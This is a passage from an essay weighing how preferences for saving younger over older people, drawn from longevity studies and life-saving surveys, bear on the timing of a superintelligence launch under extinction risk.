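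Other demographers doubt that progress is slowing. Patricio and Baudisch (2026), in *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, looked at the highest national period life expectancy for women in each year since 1836. They found only a 7 percent probability that the average yearly gain had ever changed. The gain has averaged about 0.18 years per year throughout. In their view, recent progress looks slower mainly because it has become steadier, without the large jumps that used to follow bad years.

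The two papers' results are closer than they appear. Because lives are getting longer, someone born a year later reaches old age slightly more than a year later and benefits from slightly more than a year of progress. A steady gain in period life expectancy of 0.18 years per calendar year therefore means a gain of about 0.22 or 0.23 years for each later year of birth, which is close to the lower forecasts of Andrade and colleagues. The papers differ on whether to call this a slowdown, but in both, today's young women have a modest advantage.

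There is also little sign of a fixed limit that would stop them from getting it. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026) examines people born from the mid-19th to the early 20th century in twelve populations with low death rates. Death rates rise less steeply at very old ages, and this leveling off began later in each generation, near age 100 in the most recent ones. That delay would be odd if people were already reaching a fixed limit.

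### How much the total lifespan measure changes the launch date

Even where Bostrom is right, the effect is small. Suppose an 80-year-old's total lifespan is 5 percent shorter than a 25-year-old's, and we give her 5 percent more weight, as the mildest version of Williams's formula does. If the extinction risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, giving everyone who dies waiting that much extra weight would shorten the best wait before launch, which is ten years, by about five months.

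A medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence could make the effect much larger. Bostrom imagines a treatment, some years from now, that lets people live to 200. Anyone who died before it came would have a far shorter life than everyone else, and a prioritarian would give their interests much more weight. This would favor a very early launch for the sake of people who would otherwise just miss the treatment. But everyone who expected to live long enough to get it would have much less reason to hurry, and they would be the large majority if it were only a few years away. The breakthrough is also uncertain. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) describes broad agreement that further gains in lifespan depend on whether medicine can slow aging itself, instead of treating one disease at a time.

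In poor countries, where Bostrom leaves the question open, current figures mostly count against his view. At present death rates, a newborn in Africa can expect to live about 64 years, roughly 16 fewer than an 80-year-old there has already lived. Progress could close the gap in countries such as Ethiopia and Bangladesh, where the chance of dying before seventy has been falling by more than 2 percent a year. In Nigeria it has fallen by only 0.3 percent a year, so a Nigerian born today will probably have a much shorter life than one who is already 80. Within such countries, the total lifespan measure gives more weight to the young.

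By the same measure, the Nigerian child has a stronger claim than almost anyone in Europe, young or old, and is also among the people most likely to die during a delay. Giving that child priority favors an earlier launch if the new medicine would reach Nigeria soon afterwards, and a later one if it wouldn't.

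## What people say about age when lives must be ranked

Williams thought the public should decide how much extra weight the young deserve, and economists have surveyed people on this since the early 1990s. In most of these surveys, people would save a young person before an old one. Respondents differ widely on how many old people would outweigh one young person, and few of the surveys show why people put the young first.

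The respondents were choosing between medical programs, road improvements or patients who needed intensive care, so applying their answers to superintelligence is an extrapolation.

### How many older people equal one younger person

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 1,300 Americans by telephone and had them choose between two medical programs that cost the same. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds, and the other would save some number of people, from 100 to 6,000, from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. A second question raised or lowered the number of 60-year-olds, depending on the first answer.

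The median respondent thought that saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds, though the paper also gives the figure as eight. A 20-year-old has about three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so this is more than twice the priority they would get from counting years alone. About 40 percent of respondents chose to save 200 people aged 20 even when the alternative was saving 6,000 people aged 60.

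The answers were almost the same when the younger group was 40 instead of 20, although a 40-year-old has only about twice as many years left as a 60-year-old. The ratio was highest for 30-year-olds, at eleven to one. Cropper and colleagues fitted a curve to all the answers and estimated that people would most like to save someone aged 28. The curve is much less reliable for children and 80-year-olds, because the survey didn't cover either group.

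In *Is the valuation of a QALY gained independent of age?*, Johannesson and Johansson (1997) found a far larger ratio. Their respondents considered saving one 30-year-old equivalent to saving 41 people aged 70, as Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson report in *Are Some Lives More Valuable?* (2003).

Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson's own survey, mailed to Swedes aged 18 to 65, found a much smaller preference for the young. The 1,382 people they analyzed each made seven choices between pairs of road investments, which would save between one and ten people in a given age group. A 30-year-old pedestrian counted for two to three times as much as a 70-year-old driver. Part of that difference arose because respondents valued drivers 17 to 31 percent less than pedestrians of the same age. Among drivers, one 30-year-old counted for about as much as two 70-year-olds.

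| Survey | Ages compared | Older lives equal to one younger life | Ratio of average years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | 20 and 60 | 7 or 8 | 3 |
| Cropper and colleagues | 30 and 60 | 11 | about 2.5 |
| Cropper and colleagues | 40 and 60 | 7 | 2 |
| Johannesson and Johansson | 30 and 70 | 41 | about 3.5 |
| Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson | 30 and 70 | about 2 | about 3.5 |

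In the last row, the young get less priority than a simple sum of years would give them, the opposite of what the fair innings view predicts. The Swedish answers fit a rule that adds up years of life but discounts later years by a few percent.

Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suspect that the number of questions explains part of the gap. Someone who feels strongly that the young should come first, and is asked only once, might choose one 30-year-old over ten 70-year-olds without much thought about the numbers. Given seven choices, the same person can express that feeling and still weigh the numbers. Respondents in the earlier surveys may also have imagined different causes of death at different ages, such as cancer at 30 and natural causes at 70. The Swedish survey was about road accidents, which avoids most of this problem, so its ratio is probably the most trustworthy of the three, at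 least for Swedes.

The disagreement over how much to favor the young matters less for AI than we might expect. Roughly 13 million people under 50 die each year, and about three-quarters of the world's people are under 50. If every death counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the extinction risk by about 0.77 percentage points. If a death before 50 counts twice as much as a later one, the threshold falls to a little over 0.5 points. It falls to about 0.3 points with a multiple of seven and about 0.23 with a multiple of 41. Raising the multiple about twentyfold, from two to 41, therefore only slightly more than halves the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay.

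### Which motive the answers express

People might put the young first because the young have more years to gain, have lived fewer years, or are more useful to others. Tsuchiya, Dolan and Shaw (2003), in *Measuring people's preferences regarding ageism in health*, call these reasons health maximisation, fair innings and productivity ageism.

Why people prefer to save the young matters a great deal for AI. After a successful launch, a rejuvenated 80-year-old might have about as many years to gain as a 25-year-old and be just as useful, but he would still have lived 55 years longer. A preference based on years to gain or usefulness would therefore mostly disappear, while one based on a fair innings would remain.

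In the largest experiment, the Moral Machine, published in 2018, visitors to a website made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* notes that sparing the young was the third strongest preference. But the experiment can't separate three possible reasons for that preference, because a child has lived fewer years than an old man, has more years left, and some people might expect the child to contribute more in the future.

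*Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of the UK public during the COVID-19 pandemic, was designed to remove the first motive. It described two patients with the same chance of survival and the same number of years to live if they survived. Participants who had to choose still favored the younger one, and did so more often when the older patient was less likely to survive.

People asked to choose between a younger and an older patient may not believe that both have the same number of years to gain. In a British study that combined numerical questions with discussion of people's reasons, Tsuchiya and colleagues told respondents that a treatment would help each patient for the same fixed time. Respondents tended to assume that the benefit would last for the rest of the patient's life, unless they had first answered a question about a treatment that did last that long. Their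 reasons for favoring the young included both usefulness and a fair innings.

It's hard to rule out that people who rank lives by age are judging usefulness, which doesn't always favor the young. *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, a study of attitudes in 28 countries, points out that many retired people look after grandchildren or elderly relatives.

Dolan and Tsuchiya (2005), in *Health priorities and public preferences*, came closest to isolating a fair innings preference. They asked 100 people to rank groups of patients who differed in age, past health, and their life expectancy and future health without treatment. Age had a strong effect on the rankings. This is good evidence that people care how much life someone has had, not only how much is left. The sample was small, though, and respondents could still have favored 40-year-olds because those patients probably had children at home.

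Even a pure preference for saving people who have had less life isn't necessarily a fair innings preference. Davies points out that someone who would save a child before a 70-year-old might want to put old people last, or to put children first and treat everyone else alike. Only questions that include middle-aged people can distinguish these two views. Cropper and colleagues' respondents treated 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds almost identically when comparing them with 60-year-olds, which looks more like putting old people last. But 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds are also both of working age, so a preference for saving useful people would explain the result just as well.

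The result is also hard to reconcile with Harris's threshold of seventy, since 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds are both below it. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, participants had to choose between a frailer patient of 66 and a fitter one of 82. More chose the 82-year-old, although only the 66-year-old was below the threshold.

Bostrom's example of two patients who will both die at 30 would make a better test. If the public thought the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old had equal claims to the single dose, this would suggest that people care about the age at which someone dies. If most people chose the 10-year-old, they would be favoring youth for its own sake, or because the other patient has already lived longer.

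### Whether older people also put the young first

If older people want to put the young first, they might refuse an early launch even when it would be a good bet for them personally. Cropper and colleagues found no relation between a respondent's age and how many 60-year-olds it took to equal a younger person. Johannesson and Johansson similarly didn't find that older respondents gave more weight to older lives. In the Swedish road survey, the differences between age groups were small. Respondents over 57 valued a 30-year-old pedestrian at 2.88 times a 70-year-old driver, compared with 2.22 times among younger respondents. (The paper nevertheless states that older respondents gave more weight to older lives, which doesn't fit this example.)

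Some older people explicitly gave up their own claim. *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* describes discussions of how to break ties between patients who needed intensive care during the pandemic. Most participants favored the patient with more stages of life ahead. One woman, who called herself the oldest, recalled taking two years to recover from an operation. She hoped a younger patient would have time to recover and "sail around the world on a boat with his three children".

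Other studies from the pandemic are less encouraging. *Which factors should be included in triage?* mentions an experiment about scarce ventilators in which older participants favored younger patients only after imagining that they didn't know whether they would be the younger or the older patient. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* (2025), approval of a policy that put younger patients first declined with participants' age. The paper treats this as a possible sign of self-interest, though older people might sincerely disagree with the policy.

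The results may be mixed because people find it easier to be impartial when they have nothing at stake. A 70-year-old surveyed by telephone in 1991 would not have expected a choice between two imaginary medical programs to affect her, but a 70-year-old during the pandemic could easily picture herself as the patient without a ventilator. A decision about launching superintelligence would resemble the pandemic case, so older people's answers about imaginary programs probably overstate how much they would give up.

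Cropper and colleagues' survey offers another reason for caution. It also asked people to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives later. For every person not saved today, the median respondent wanted 2.3 people saved five years from now, or about three people saved ten years from now. The respondent's age did matter here. Each additional ten years of age added about one percentage point to the yearly rate at which people discounted future lives over periods of up to ten years, and 0.7 points to the rate over 25 years or more.

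Older respondents were as willing as younger ones to save the young first, but less willing to wait for the benefits. Self-interest might explain this, since a 75-year-old is unlikely to benefit from a program that starts saving lives in 25 years. But the 40 percent who said they had considered the effect on themselves or their families were not significantly more likely to choose the program that saved lives now.

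### Wording, forced choices and Germany

People in some surveys don't put the young first. In *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, a German survey from 2011, 50.2 percent agreed that elderly patients should get preferential treatment, and 45.4 percent disagreed. The youngest and oldest respondents seemed slightly more likely to agree than the middle-aged, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. People of lower or middle social status agreed more often.

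Germans may have different values from Britons and Americans. In the Moral Machine, for example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. But the German question also differed from the others. Someone who hears that "the elderly" should get preferential treatment may think of a frail woman waiting too long for a doctor and agree that she should be seen sooner, but might still give the last ventilator to a 20-year-old.

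Many surveys also make people choose between the younger patient and the older one, so a respondent who would rather toss a coin, as Harris would, has no way to say so. A slight preference, or even a guess, then looks the same as a firm belief that the young should come first. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* describes an Australian survey designed to measure how much this matters by letting some respondents answer that the two groups are equal and forcing the others to choose.

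The exact ratios are especially doubtful. If saving one 20-year-old is as good as saving two 40-year-olds, and saving one 40-year-old is as good as saving three 60-year-olds, then saving one 20-year-old should be as good as saving six 60-year-olds. Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, tested whether people's answers about age were consistent in this way, and very few were. A government could reasonably conclude from such surveys that the public cares about age, but it would be making a mistake if it used a ratio of seven to one in a formula for choosing a launch date.

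### Extinction risk in exchange for longer life

No published survey appears to have asked people of different ages how much extinction risk they would accept in return for longer lives or faster growth, though pollsters have asked about the risk and the benefits separately.

*my hobby running deranged surveys*, a blog post about informal online polls of Americans, reports that 66 percent would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, while 14 percent would not. Six percent thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75 percent thought it was a bad one. At least some people must therefore want the main benefit that supporters of speed hope for but oppose the technology that might provide it. They may doubt that AI would deliver it or think the danger is too great, but the polls don't show which.

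People also seem to care more about good health than about long life. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64 percent of respondents said they would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. That fits the calculations in which young people have more reason to hurry if life after launch would be better than if it would be longer.

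On the other side, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies in which 2,147 people in the United States and China thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Independent safety standards had the support of 86 percent if these would slow development, but the question didn't mention that slower development might also delay cures.

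There is some evidence that older people worry less about extinction. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62 percent of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29 percent of those 65 and over. The two groups differed more in how concerned they were than in how likely they thought extinction was. We would expect this if people worried mainly about their own remaining years, but young people might be more anxious about the future for other reasons.

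The closest thing to the missing question is on the website *should we build asi*, where visitors imagine a global vote on building superintelligence, with a 90 percent chance of utopia, in which people live as long as they want, and a 10 percent chance of extinction. Voters can choose to build it or not, but they can't choose to wait until the risk is lower. On Bostrom's simplest figures, a purely selfish voter of any age would vote to build it, so the vote would hardly show the disagreement between a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old.

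A better question would give respondents a choice between a launch today at a 20 percent risk of extinction and a launch in ten years at 5 percent, and state what a successful launch would do for their health. The researchers could then raise or lower today's risk until each person changed their choice. They could also vary the delay, and whether the resulting medicine added 20 years of life or several centuries.

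An 80-year-old man who switched at 15 percent, far below the 64 percent implied by his own odds of survival, might be protecting the young, or he might just dislike risk. The survey could separate these motives by also offering him a hypothetical operation with the same odds and benefits but no risk to anyone else. If he accepted a 50 percent risk in the operation but only 15 percent in the launch, the difference would be a fair measure of what he would give up for others. The survey should also record whether he has grandchildren and whether he believes the medicine would work. Commenters on the informal polls suggested that many people reject anything they consider impossible, however attractive it sounds.

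Such a survey would need many people over 75. The Swedish road survey included no one over 65, and almost everyone with a strong personal reason to want an immediate launch is older than that.

### What people want and what is fair

A respondent might prefer one policy for herself but think another is fairer. *Preferences as fairness judgments* argues that surveys meant to guide public spending should ask which policy respondents think is fairer. Surveys about AI could usefully ask both questions, because the answers serve different purposes.

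People's views about fairness are evidence of what is fair, but even the majority can be wrong. The Swedish respondents valued drivers less than pedestrians of the same age, perhaps because they held drivers more responsible for accidents, but few people would conclude that ambulance crews should leave drivers until last. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson don't propose that governments should necessarily apply their results, and they note that many philosophers would reject the assumptions behind them. If most people thought that an 80-year-old's life was worth a fortieth of a 25-year-old's, it would make sense to ask them why before acting on that view.

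For consent, what people want for themselves matters more than how they would rank lives. If most 80-year-olds said they would wait ten years so that their grandchildren faced a lower risk, a government that delayed AI would be doing what most of them wanted.
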